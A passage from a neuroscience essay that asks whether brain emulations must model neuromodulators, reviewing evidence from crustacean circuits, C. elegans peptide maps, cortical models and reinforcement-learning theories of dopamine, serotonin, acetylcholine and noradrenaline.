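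Colangelo and colleagues collected measurements of distances and decay times for their model, and counted release sites in the cortex of two-week-old rats. Their figures can be used to roughly estimate how much of the tissue a modulator could reach if every site released it at once.

| Modulator | Assumed reach | Decay time for volume release | Release sites per 1,000 µm³ | Tissue within reach of a site |
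|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 5 µm | 609 ms | 0.39 | 18% |
| Dopamine | 2 µm | 400 ms | 0.27 | 1% |
| Serotonin | 3 µm | 440 ms | 0.17 | 2% |

The last column assumes that sites are scattered at random. It is only a guide, because the dopamine distance comes from the striatum and the serotonin distance from the brainstem, and some receptors respond to the low concentrations found farther away. Even so, the numbers make it unlikely that neuromodulators spread evenly through the tissue. A single neuron's branches extend for hundreds of micrometres, so it can receive a neuromodulator at a few spots and almost none elsewhere.

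Dopamine release is also faster and more selective than the image of a chemical bath implies. In *Dopamine Secretion Is Mediated by Sparse Active Zone-like Release Sites* (2018), Liu, Kaeser and colleagues found that only about 30% of dopamine varicosities in the mouse striatum had the protein scaffold that ordinary synapses use for fast release. Deleting one scaffold protein nearly abolished the dopamine release that a spike normally triggers. So most varicosities were probably silent, and the rest released dopamine quickly at particular points.

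Some modulators do spread widely in some places. Colangelo and colleagues cite recordings from the mouse hippocampus in which acetylcholine rose evenly across hundreds of micrometres, and many fibres firing together could produce the same effect elsewhere. Estimates of the share of acetylcholine varicosities that form synapses in the rodent cortex range from 14% to 66%, so anatomists can't yet say whether acetylcholine there is released mainly at synapses or mainly diffuses from varicosities without them.

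### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

The clearest case of modulators reconfiguring a circuit is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of roughly 30 neurons that moves the stomach's teeth and filter. It keeps working in a dish, and physiologists can recognise each type of neuron and record how it affects the others. Eve Marder, Ronald Harris-Warrick and their colleagues have used it for decades to study how much of a circuit's behaviour a known wiring diagram can explain.

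One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about once a second. A pacemaker group of one AB neuron and two PD neurons fires a burst, which inhibits the LP and PY neurons. When the burst ends, LP recovers and fires first, then PY, and then the pacemaker fires again. The wiring seems to explain the whole sequence.

The ganglion normally receives modulators from neurons elsewhere through a single nerve. When that nerve is blocked, the rhythm slows sharply or stops, although every connection inside the ganglion is still there. Adding a modulator to the dish can restart it, and the choice of modulator determines the pattern. Flamm and Harris-Warrick (1986) showed in lobsters that dopamine, serotonin and octopamine each produced a different version of the pyloric rhythm. Dopamine excited the LP and PY neurons but inhibited the PD neurons.

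Modulators can change which neurons belong to a circuit. Weimann, Meyrand and Marder (1991) described crab neurons that sometimes fire with the pyloric rhythm and sometimes with the slower rhythm that drives the teeth. Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder (1990) found that one peptide fused two lobster rhythms into a new one.

A modulator's effect on a circuit depends partly on which cells have receptors for it. Swensen and Marder (2001) studied six modulators that all switch on the same electrical current in crab neurons. They affected the rhythm differently because each acted on a different set of cells.

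These experiments show that the same connections can produce different rhythms under different modulators, so we can't predict the rhythm from the connections alone. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes neuromodulation as strengthening or selecting some connections from a larger set of possible circuits. A spiking network with fixed parameters could copy one of the crab's rhythms but could not switch to the others.

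How much this matters in a large brain is less certain. The ganglion has only one or a few neurons of each type, so changing a single type can change the whole circuit. In a cortex with thousands of similar cells, some of these effects might average out. The ganglion also produces rhythms for chewing and filtering food, and a circuit that recognises faces may not depend on modulators in the same way. The crab results also don't suggest that modulators are hard to simulate, since adding one current to a model is easy once someone knows which cells need it.

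### Signals outside the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and the most complete connectome of any animal, so researchers can compare wiring with activity across most of its nervous system. Randi and colleagues made worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron for a fraction of a second and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response.

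The connectome predicted these responses badly. Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to respond than distant pairs, but many showed no response. The team built a model from the wiring, with signs taken from gene activity, and compared its predictions with the measured response strengths. The model scored below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Adjusting the connection strengths and signs to fit the data helped, but the fit remained poor.

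To see whether signals outside synapses explained some of the gap, the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring slightly better. The most convincing example was the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses. In normal worms, three types of neuron that carry receptors for RID's peptides responded strongly when RID was stimulated. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

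A wider search found 53 neuron pairs that responded in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants. Their signals were about as fast as those of other pairs, and some arrived in under a second. So peptides in the worm can apparently carry fast signals between neurons, as ordinary transmitters do, as well as slowly changing how a neuron behaves.

However, the mutation may affect more than peptide release. *The exocytosis regulator complexin controls spontaneous synaptic vesicle release* reports that worms without UNC-31 also release less transmitter from ordinary vesicles where nerves meet muscles. Worms lacking an enzyme needed to make most peptides did not show this reduction, so UNC-31 seems to help ordinary synapses directly. Some of the 53 pairs might therefore have lost a synaptic route. Mutants can also adapt over their lives. In *Loss of neuropeptidergic regulation of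 cholinergic transmission induces homeostatic compensation*, muscle cells adjusted to keep synapses at their usual strength. A lost synaptic route is somewhat less likely for RID, because its shortest wired routes to those three targets all rely on fragile, single-contact synapses that appear in just one of four mapped worms. Longer wired routes remain possible. Repeating the atlas in worms that lack the peptide-making enzyme would help to settle the other cases.

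The signals in the atlas may also differ from those in a healthy, moving worm, because the engineered worms crawled at a fraction of normal speed even before the team immobilised them for imaging.

### The peptide map and the serotonin study

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where peptide signals could go. It combines the positions of neurons, the genes each neuron uses and laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The map records a possible link if one neuron makes a peptide and another has a receptor for it. An earlier map, *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016), showed that dopamine, serotonin and similar modulators form a star-shaped network, in which a few neurons broadcast to many. The peptide network is denser and less centralised. According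 to UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, it also reaches parts of the nervous system that are isolated in the wired connectome.

The size of the map depends on how far one assumes peptides travel. *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) uses a version with 54,035 directed links, about 59% of all possible pairs of neurons. OpenWorm's *DD006 Neuropeptidergic Connectome Integration*, a design document from a project that simulates the worm, lists 31,479, probably because it counts only short-range links. In both versions, the links show where signalling is possible, and most may carry little or nothing at a given moment.

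A single neuromodulator can act through several receptors that have different effects. Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System*, studied a neuron that releases serotonin when the worm feeds, which makes the worm slow down and eat more. They deleted receptor genes in many combinations and found that three receptors together produce the slowing and three others modify it. Some of the main receptors respond to a sudden rise in serotonin and others to a lasting one, so the same total amount can have different effects depending on its timing.

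The team also recorded activity across the brain and mapped where each serotonin receptor occurs. Together, the receptor map and the synaptic wiring helped predict which neurons changed their activity when serotonin was released, but neither was enough by itself. The result is encouraging for emulation because researchers can label receptors in preserved tissue.

### Do peptide signals improve predictions?

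Randi and colleagues tested how well different descriptions of the worm predicted its spontaneous activity. Synapse counts predicted it poorly, the wiring-based model somewhat better, and the measured responses best. The measured responses include the effects of peptides, but they also reflect the true strengths, signs and delays of the synapses, for which the wiring-based model used guesses. The comparison therefore can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

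Unknown synaptic strengths could explain much of the mismatch. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* addresses this apparent mismatch with a model that uses only the connections in the connectome and fits their strengths to recordings in which researchers stimulated neurons. The better such a model accounts for the data, the less of the mismatch needs to be attributed to peptides. Wiring-based models also reproduce some large-scale behaviour well. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from 2025, imitates the switching between forward and backward crawling far more realistically than earlier models, but misses subtler responses in the functional maps.

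Newer models that include signals outside synapses mostly address other questions. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) treats each of 281 worm neurons as a simple on-off unit and adds a layer for peptides and modulators such as dopamine. Neurons average about 79 links each in that layer, compared with 8 in the synaptic layer. The added layer still typically did not produce large-scale activity by itself, which fits the idea that modulators shape activity that synapses generate.

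Sunil and colleagues compared the peptide map with an estimate of how signals spread through the wiring over many steps. They divide communication into four types and argue that each serves different functions, such as reinforcing movement circuits or keeping the animal alive. Their counts make the division look less sharp, because peptide links cover about 66% of the neuron pairs that the wiring connects unusually strongly, 60% of the other pairs it connects and 52% of the pairs it doesn't connect. The peptide network is so dense that much of its overlap with the wiring would occur by chance.

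Three neurons, CANL, CANR and M4, are each essential for the worm's survival, and all three have few synapses but many possible peptide links. Those links could provide metabolic support.

None of this work measures how much adding peptides improves a model's predictions. The OpenWorm document appears to plan a suitable test, which is to add peptides to a simulation and compare it with Randi and colleagues' mutants. But almost any model would fit the 1,310 reliable responses better with tens of thousands of extra links to adjust. A fair comparison would test the model on recordings left out of the fitting, and would compare the real peptide map with a shuffled one that has the same number of links. So far, the worm provides good evidence that peptides carry signals, but much weaker evidence about how much accuracy a model loses without them.

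### Neuropeptides in the mammalian cortex

Mammals could have a similar hidden network. In *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* (2019), Smith and colleagues examined gene activity in 22,439 mouse cortical neurons. Almost every neuron had active genes for at least one neuropeptide and at least one neuropeptide receptor. They found 18 peptide genes and 29 receptor genes, which formed 37 matching pairs. Different neuron types used different combinations, so each pair could define its own network.

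An active gene shows that a cell can probably make a peptide or a receptor, but not when the cell releases the peptide, how far the peptide travels or whether it changes anything. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusion may suit a tiny worm better than a large mammalian brain. I think this only partly supports leaving peptides out of an emulation, because neighbouring neurons in the cortex are often only 10 or 20 µm apart, and a peptide could cover that distance in about a second no matter how large the rest of the brain is.

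### Adding acetylcholine to a detailed cortical model

Colangelo and colleagues added modulators to an existing model of the young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model's 163,528 neurons have realistic shapes and ion channels, so it is far more detailed than the fly model. They stained rat tissue to measure the density of release sites in each layer, placed sites in the model at matching densities and assigned them to 281 acetylcholine fibres, 102 dopamine fibres and 53 serotonin fibres.

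The team left the model's existing ion channels and synapses alone. When a fibre fired, it opened an additional conductance in the receiving neuron, which added a current of the form

$$I = g(t)\,(v - E)$$

Here g(t) rises when acetylcholine arrives and then decays, v is the neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage towards which the current pulls it. The current moves the neuron towards firing when E is 0 mV and away from firing when E is −80 mV. The team chose E, the size of g and some of g's timing for each cell type from published experiments. Acetylcholine excited neurons in the deep layers and several kinds of inhibitory cell, but inhibited the main excitatory neurons in the middle and upper layers.

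The team tested two versions. In the synaptic version, each release site affected one spot on one neuron, and the effect decayed over 241 ms. In the volume version, each site affected every branch within 5 µm, with less effect further out, and the decay took 609 ms. A single fibre reached about 7,100 neurons on average in the volume version, compared with about 300 in the synaptic version.

Before stimulation, the network produced slow waves about twice a second, with many neurons firing together as they do in deep sleep. The team then activated the acetylcholine fibres at 20 Hz for two seconds. In the synaptic version, the power of the slow waves fell by 68%. In the volume version, it fell by 78% when a tenth of the fibres were active and by 99% when nine-tenths were. Neurons stopped firing in step, much as they do in animals when researchers activate acetylcholine neurons with light.

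The loss of slow waves followed from many small effects on individual cells and was not programmed directly. This supports the idea that a modulator can be added to a detailed model one effect at a time. But physiologists already knew this result, and the team tuned the starting state to sit near the boundary between synchronised and unsynchronised activity, where a modest change can have a large effect.

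Colangelo and colleagues conclude that synaptic release, or weak volume release, matches experiments better, because strong volume release nearly abolished the waves. I don't think we can infer much from this about how acetylcholine travels in a real cortex. They note that the volume version delivered a much larger total conductance. A weaker dose spread over the same distance might therefore have matched equally well.

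The results for the other modulators are less secure. The paper gives two figures for how much dopamine reduced the slow waves, about 49% in its results section and 30% in its discussion. Most of the data on how dopamine affects each cell type came from slices of a different part of the cortex, to which researchers had applied high doses. Serotonin cut the waves by 87% and produced a faster rhythm of 5 to 8 Hz, which the paper presents as a prediction for others to test.

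The model also leaves out much of what acetylcholine does. Simulated acetylcholine doesn't close potassium channels or reduce transmitter release, because nobody has measured those effects in enough cell types. It doesn't change learning either, so it can bring the simulated cortex out of a sleep-like state but would not improve its memory.

### Where neuromodulators stand on the ladder

Most of the evidence in people comes from drugs and disease. Scopolamine blocks one family of acetylcholine receptors. Healthy volunteers who take it can still repeat a short list of numbers but have trouble learning new material. This is a blocking experiment, on the third rung of the ladder. The effect is fairly specific, since the volunteers stay awake and their short-term memory mostly works. But the drug reaches the whole brain and body, so the experiment can't show where acetylcholine matters.

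People with the most common severe form of narcolepsy have lost most of the neurons that make the neuropeptide orexin. They fall asleep abruptly during the day, and strong emotion can make their muscles go limp. These neurons also release fast transmitters, so the human disease alone doesn't prove that a lack of orexin causes the symptoms. But dogs with a faulty orexin receptor have the same symptoms even though their orexin neurons survive, which makes lost orexin signaling a much more likely cause.

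The crab ganglion reaches the fifth rung for its own rhythms. A fixed mixture of modulators would give it only one pattern, and the animal needs several. For learning in mammals, the best evidence concerns the timing of dopamine. Steinberg and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, trained rats to expect sugar water after one cue and then added a second cue. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because the first already predicts the reward. When the team used light to activate dopamine neurons just as the reward arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. The same stimulation between trials had no such effect. The bursts were artificial, but a constant dopamine level could not reproduce this result, because the effect depended on when the dopamine came.

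Treatment for Parkinson's disease is a rough human parallel. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and the drug levodopa raises dopamine without restoring its normal timing. Many patients move much better, so for some purposes an adequate level seems to be enough. But in *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly found that patients taking their medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients who had stopped taking it showed the reverse. They suggest that bad outcomes normally make dopamine dip briefly, and that the drug fills in the dips. If that is right, an emulation with its dopamine fixed at a healthy average might move normally but learn poorly from its mistakes.

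## Whether neuromodulation reduces to a few global parameters

An emulation that lets dopamine vary needs at least one number for the dopamine level at each moment. One number might be enough for the whole brain, or each patch of tissue might need its own. The same is true of noradrenaline, serotonin, acetylcholine and the neuropeptides. If a few numbers are enough for the whole brain, neuromodulators would be among the easiest factors to add to a spiking network.

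### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that neuromodulation reduces to a few global parameters has at least three versions. Let θ_i be a property of neuron i that modulators can change, such as its firing threshold. Let θ_i⁰ be its value without modulators, and let m_k(t) be the level of modulator k at time t.

In the uniform version, a modulator has the same effect, a_k, on every cell:

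$$\theta_i(t) = \theta_i^0 + \sum_k a_k\, m_k(t)$$

In the receptor-map version, each modulator still has a single level for the whole brain, but each cell responds to it in its own fixed way, R_ik, which depends mainly on the cell's receptors:

$$\theta_i(t) = \theta_i^0 + \sum_k R_{ik}\, m_k(t)$$

In the local version, the level also depends on the cell's position, x_i:

$$\theta_i(t) = \theta_i^0 + \sum_k R_{ik}\, m_k(x_i,t)$$

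All three equations simply add the effects of different modulators together, which real cells may not do.

The local version is necessary when levels in different places change independently over time. A modeller can build a lasting difference into R_ik instead, such as a factor of two if one region always receives twice as much acetylcholine as another because it has twice as many fibres.

For the fly model's 127,400 neurons and four modulators, the uniform version adds four changing numbers and four effect sizes. The receptor-map version also has four changing numbers, but it needs 509,600 fixed ones. If a modeller divided the brain into 1,000 patches, the local version would have 4,000 changing numbers. All of these counts are small compared with the model's 50 million connections.

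The uniform version is an accurate coarse-graining if a modulator's level rises and falls in step everywhere, and if differences between cells don't affect the outcome. Such differences can matter even when the average effect is unchanged. Suppose steady input holds g at 6.5 mV in two of the integrate-and-fire neurons from the first section, which need a 7 mV rise to fire. If a modulator lowers both thresholds by 0.4 mV, neither neuron fires. If it lowers one threshold by 0.8 mV and leaves the other alone, the average change is the same, but the neuron with the lowered threshold fires about 16 times a second.

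The receptor-map version allows for such differences, but it still requires the modulator's level to rise and fall together everywhere and the map to stay fixed during the run. In real brains, receptor levels sometimes change. Fly astrocytes keep more dopamine receptors on their surface after exposure to tyramine, and mouse amygdala astrocytes make more noradrenaline receptors for days after a frightening event. A modeller could give some entries in the map their own slow equations to capture such changes.

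The local version is accurate if the neuromodulator level is nearly the same throughout each patch. A patch might cover a whole region when many fibres fire together, but otherwise dopamine's short reach could make the patches only a few micrometres wide.

### Doya's proposal

The best-known argument for reducing neuromodulation to a few signals comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators correspond to four quantities in such a program.

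The program estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total future reward it expects from there. When it moves from situation s_t to s_(t+1) and receives reward r, it calculates the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then corrects its estimate:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and α is the learning rate. To choose between actions with estimated values Q(a), the program can use the softmax rule:

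$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

When β is large, the program nearly always picks the best action. When β is close to zero, it picks almost at random.

Suppose a rat hears a tone, which it values at 2, and then sees a lever, which it values at 5, but has not yet received a reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the rat had undervalued the tone. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the tone's value rises to 2.25. If the rat later chooses between two levers worth 3 and 2, it picks the better one 73% of the time when the inverse temperature β is 1.

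| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of changing it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Error, δ | An error of 0 would leave the tone's value at 2 |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Lowering γ to 0.5 cuts the error from 2.5 to 0.5 |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Raising α to 0.5 lifts the tone's new value from 2.25 to 3.25 |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse randomness of choice, β | Raising β to 3 lifts choice of the better lever from 73% to 95% |

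Dopamine differs from the other three neuromodulators because the error it signals changes with every event, while the quantities they represent could stay almost constant for minutes. An emulation would therefore have to update its dopamine signal quickly even if Doya's mapping is right.

The evidence is strongest for dopamine. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where Doya works, describes more mixed results for serotonin. Serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and several laboratories made animals more patient by activating these neurons with light. Both findings are consistent with serotonin raising γ. But other experiments linked the same neurons to switching between choices after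 the rewards changed, and a 2021 model used serotonin to adjust the learning rate, which Doya's mapping assigns to acetylcholine.

Yu and Dayan (2005) assigned the roles differently. In their theory, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, as when an animal knows that a cue is accurate only 70% of the time. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, as when the rule linking cue and reward suddenly changes. Both theories use a few brain-wide signals, so their disagreement about what each modulator represents isn't evidence against reducing neuromodulation to a few global parameters.

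These theories describe an animal's choices, but an emulation has to reproduce its neurons, and no neuron in a spiking network has a parameter γ. To make the emulation more patient, a modeller would need to know which thresholds and synapses serotonin changes, and by how much. A single serotonin signal could raise γ by exciting some cells and inhibiting others, so Doya's mapping could be entirely correct about behaviour even if serotonin did not affect all neurons in the same way.

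### Adaptive gain

Adaptive gain theory connects choices to neurons more directly. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, proposed that noradrenaline controls gain, or how sharply neurons distinguish strong inputs from weak ones. A common way to write a neuron's response to input x is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Gx}}$$

where G is the gain. With G = 1, inputs of +1 and −1 produce responses of 0.73 and 0.27. With G = 3, the responses are 0.95 and 0.05. The softmax rule has the same form for two actions, with β in place of G and the difference between their values in place of x, which makes it plausible that a change in neural gain could also change how consistently an animal chooses.

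The theory depends on when noradrenaline arrives. When an animal is doing well at a task, locus coeruleus neurons fire at a moderate rate between events and in a short burst when something relevant happens. The burst raises gain just as the animal needs to respond, which helps it exploit what it knows. When the task stops paying off, the neurons fire steadily at a higher rate. Gain then stays high for all inputs, including irrelevant ones, and the animal becomes distractible and tries other things.

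More noradrenaline can therefore mean less random choice during a burst and more random choice when the steady level is high. A model that converted the current noradrenaline level directly into β would get one of these cases wrong. A single brain-wide signal fits the theory only if the model tracks the signal's recent history or treats the steady level and the bursts as separate variables.

Human brain scans give the idea some support. Munn, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The ascending arousal system shapes neural dynamics to mediate awareness of cognitive states*, found that brief increases in activity in the locus coeruleus and in the basal forebrain, a major source of acetylcholine, had precisely timed relationships with changes in activity patterns across the cortex. These correlations don't show that a change in gain caused the new patterns.

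### Predicting brain activity from arousal

Arousal may explain much of the brain's spontaneous activity. Raut, Snyder and colleagues (2021), in *Global waves synchronize the brain's functional systems with fluctuating arousal*, proposed that arousal-linked waves travelling across the brain are the main process behind spontaneous changes in functional MRI signals. Raut, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics*, used a single measure of arousal, the diameter of a mouse's pupil, to reconstruct activity across its cortex. According to *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences in functional brain networks*, predictive models in rodents show that arousal alone can explain "a large fraction" of spontaneous brain activity.

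In *Cortical Networks Relating to Arousal Are Differentially Coupled to Neural Activity and Hemodynamics*, the correlation between pupil diameter and the average voltage of the mouse cortex peaked at about 0.5, so a straight-line prediction from the pupil would explain about a quarter of the variance in that average. This is a simpler comparison than the 2025 reconstruction, which used the pupil's recent history as well as its current size.

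The recent history of one variable can sometimes reveal the state of a system with several variables. The history of a tide gauge, for example, reflects the positions of both the sun and the moon, because their effects repeat at different intervals. Likewise, a good reconstruction from the pupil's recent history suggests that a few shared variables drive much of the brain's spontaneous activity, but it doesn't show that there is only one.

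It also does not show that the shared variable is a neuromodulator. *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone* used ultrasound to image blood flow throughout the brains of awake mice. Arousal produced a wave that ran from deeper structures to the cortex. Raising or lowering locus coeruleus activity with light changed the strength of the blood signal but left the wave largely intact. A modeller who added only a noradrenaline level would therefore miss much of what pupil diameter predicts.

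An emulation also needs the activity that arousal does not predict. A large, slow wave can account for most of the variance in a recording while the small remainder encodes what the animal sees or decides. Similarly, *Evidence for domain-general arousal from semantic and neuroimaging meta-analyses reconciles opposing views on arousal* found that, across human studies, a shared cortical network was active during very different kinds of arousal, from cognitive tasks to sexual behaviour, but each kind also had its own pattern across the cortex.

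Modellers can still get useful results from treating arousal as a few changing numbers. In *Arousal-driven critical roaming reproduces human functional connectivity dynamics*, Pathak and Battaglia (2026) used a whole-brain model in which the cortex's excitability, sensitivity to input and noise level drift over time. They meant the drift to help the model reproduce the continual changes in how closely the activity of different human brain regions is linked, which models with fixed settings had captured only partly. The model shows what a few parameters can do for broad patterns of activity, but it doesn't test whether they are enough for perception or memory.

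### Dopamine neurons that carry different signals

The error in Doya's scheme is a single number, so every dopamine neuron should carry roughly the same signal. Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*. They recorded more than 300 individual dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the brain's main sources of dopamine, while mice moved through a virtual maze and made decisions.

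The dopamine neurons responded to reward, but many also responded to what the mouse saw, how it moved or what it had chosen. They fell into groups with different combinations of responses, and neighbouring neurons were more likely to belong to the same group. An emulation that used a single brain-wide dopamine level would lose these differences.

Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), a team that included several researchers from the 2019 study, replied in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* that the neurons might still be reporting errors. They suggested that the brain estimates value by adding up contributions from many features of a situation, and that each dopamine neuron reports the error for some of those features. In a simple version with n features, the error for feature j is

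$$\delta_j = \frac{r_{t+1}}{n} + \gamma V_j(s_{t+1}) - V_j(s_t)$$

where V_j is that feature's contribution to the value. Adding up the errors for all the features gives the ordinary error.

The rat in the earlier example valued the tone at 2 and the lever at 5. Suppose the sight of the lever contributes 0 to the first value and 4 to the second, while the rat's location contributes 2 to the first and 1 to the second. The error for sight is 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6, and the error for location is 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. One neuron fires more and the other less, but the errors still add up to 2.5.

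The reply explains why different neurons could respond to different things, but it doesn't show that one dopamine level is enough for an emulation. One level is enough only if the neurons' signals mix completely before they reach a synapse, so that the synapse receives only their total. Otherwise, different synapses learn from different errors.

Dopamine signals seem unlikely to mix completely across the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that neurons projecting to different parts of the striatum carried different signals during learning. A model would therefore need at least one dopamine level for each of those parts. Signals might still mix within a part, but dopamine's short reach makes that uncertain.

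### Local noradrenaline and acetylcholine

Noradrenaline was long the best candidate for a brain-wide signal, because a small group of cells in the locus coeruleus supplies it to most of the brain. But Totah, Neves and colleagues (2018) found that in anaesthetised rats, the whole population of locus coeruleus neurons seldom fired together.

In *Modular organization of the brainstem noradrenaline system coordinates opposing learning states*, Uematsu, Tan and colleagues (2017) showed that locus coeruleus neurons projecting to the amygdala promoted fear learning in rats. A separate group projecting to the medial prefrontal cortex helped the rats stop responding to a cue that no longer predicted a shock. A model with a single noradrenaline level could not strengthen one kind of learning without affecting the other. But strongly unpleasant events activated the neurons together, so noradrenaline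 can act as a brain-wide signal at some moments and a local one at others.

The case for local acetylcholine is less clear. During REM sleep, when activity in most of the cortex resembles wakefulness, slow waves can appear in some regions, more often where acetylcholine fibres are sparse. The receptor-map version could account for this pattern, because fibre density doesn't change from minute to minute. Recordings of acetylcholine rising in one region while falling in another would be better evidence for the local version.

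### Hundreds of peptides may not mean hundreds of variables

Mammals have roughly a hundred neuropeptide genes, many of which encode more than one peptide. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that even the small stomatogastric ganglion responds to more than 30 substances. These numbers seem to rule out reducing neuromodulation to a few parameters.

The number of parameters needed depends on how many independent patterns of change the substances produce, which can be smaller than the number of substances. If ten peptides always rose together, or if all ten opened the same channels in the same cells, one variable could replace them. The crab's six modulators count separately because they act on different cells, even though they all affect the same current.

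No one has made this count for the mammalian cortex, and the gene data in the previous section can't provide it. So the large number of peptides is a reason for caution, but we can't tell from it which version of the hypothesis is right.

### A model with regional receptor differences

*Spatially structured heterogeneity shapes large-scale cortical dynamics in a model of the human cortex* (Dalla Porta, Fousek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a receptor map adds to a model of the human cortex. The team divided the cortex into 68 regions and linked them according to brain scans of nerve fibres. Each region had one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons, and an adaptation term that reduced activity after a period of firing. Acetylcholine weakens adaptation in real neurons by closing potassium channels, so the team gave weaker adaptation to regions where the genes for two common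 acetylcholine receptors were more active.

The team then changed the average level of adaptation, much as a brain-wide change in acetylcholine might. At low adaptation, the model produced irregular activity that peaked at about 11 Hz, as in waking. At high adaptation, it produced slow waves typical of deep sleep. At intermediate levels, some regions produced slow waves while others kept producing wake-like activity, as can happen in people during lapses of attention.

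A comparison model with the same adaptation everywhere also moved between waking-like and sleep-like activity, so the uniform version was enough for the broad change. The receptor map improved coordination and communication between regions by modest amounts:

- In the sleep-like state, a measure of how consistently the waves in different regions kept a delay between them was 0.073 with the real map. It averaged 0.065 when the team shuffled the map between regions.
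- In the awake-like state, the team stimulated one region and measured how much its activity helped to predict activity in the others. The score was 1.38 with the gene map and 1.23 in the uniform model.
- A second map, made from brain scans of one receptor type, raised the score only to 1.28. Random values with the same average and spread as the gene map did about as well as the real map.

In the awake-like state, then, much of the improvement in communication may have come simply because regions differed from one another, not because of where the receptors were.

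*New brain model suggests how regional chemistry shapes large-scale neural activity*, published by EBRAINS, the European research network whose software the team used, described the model as new evidence that receptor differences help shape how activity and information move across the brain. The model is evidence only that they could, because the key comparisons were between versions of the model, not between the model and recordings from people. A version with more coordinated activity isn't necessarily more accurate.

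In *Dynamical consequences of regional heterogeneity in the brain's transcriptional landscape*, Deco, Kringelbach and colleagues (2021) found that including regional differences in receptor gene expression improved a whole-brain model's match to human functional MRI. But those genes were for the receptors that handle fast excitation and inhibition, so the result supports modelling regions differently without showing that neuromodulators are the reason.

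The 2026 model represents acetylcholine with one changing number and a fixed map of 68 values. This is a large reduction and an example of the receptor-map version, although the model is sometimes taken as a case against reduction. It can't test the local version, because acetylcholine in the model never changes independently in different regions.

A spiking emulation would need a much more detailed map, because cells within a region respond differently. Researchers have begun to collect such data. A project described by EBRAINS fitted integrate-and-fire models to recordings of neurons before and during exposure to neuromodulators.

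### Circuits that match until a modulator arrives

Even a complete receptor map would not be enough if the rest of the model were slightly wrong. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell crustacean circuit with different synapses and neuron properties, and found that very different settings could produce almost identical activity. A modeller who adjusts an emulation until its normal activity looks right could therefore choose the wrong settings without knowing it.

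Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009), in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, tested how modulators affect such circuits. They used a computer to inject currents into pairs of neurons from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion as though the two neurons inhibited each other, so that the pairs could fire in alternating bursts. They varied the strength of this artificial inhibition and of a second current that helps a neuron recover from inhibition, then added either serotonin or oxotremorine, a drug that activates one family of acetylcholine receptors.

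On the whole, both substances reliably increased the range of settings at which the neurons alternated and, on average, made the rhythm faster. But at some settings the rhythm became slower.

Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation*. Two neurons that inhibit each other can take turns firing in two ways. In a release circuit, the active neuron's voltage falls until it stops inhibiting its partner, which then starts to fire. In an escape circuit, the inhibited neuron recovers until it becomes active and silences its partner. The two kinds of circuit can have such similar rhythms that recordings of their spikes aren't enough to tell them apart.

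The team added the same artificial modulatory current to both, with these average results in eight experiments:

| | Escape circuit | Release circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm before | 0.236 Hz | 0.289 Hz |
| Rhythm with the current | 0.237 Hz | 0.220 Hz |
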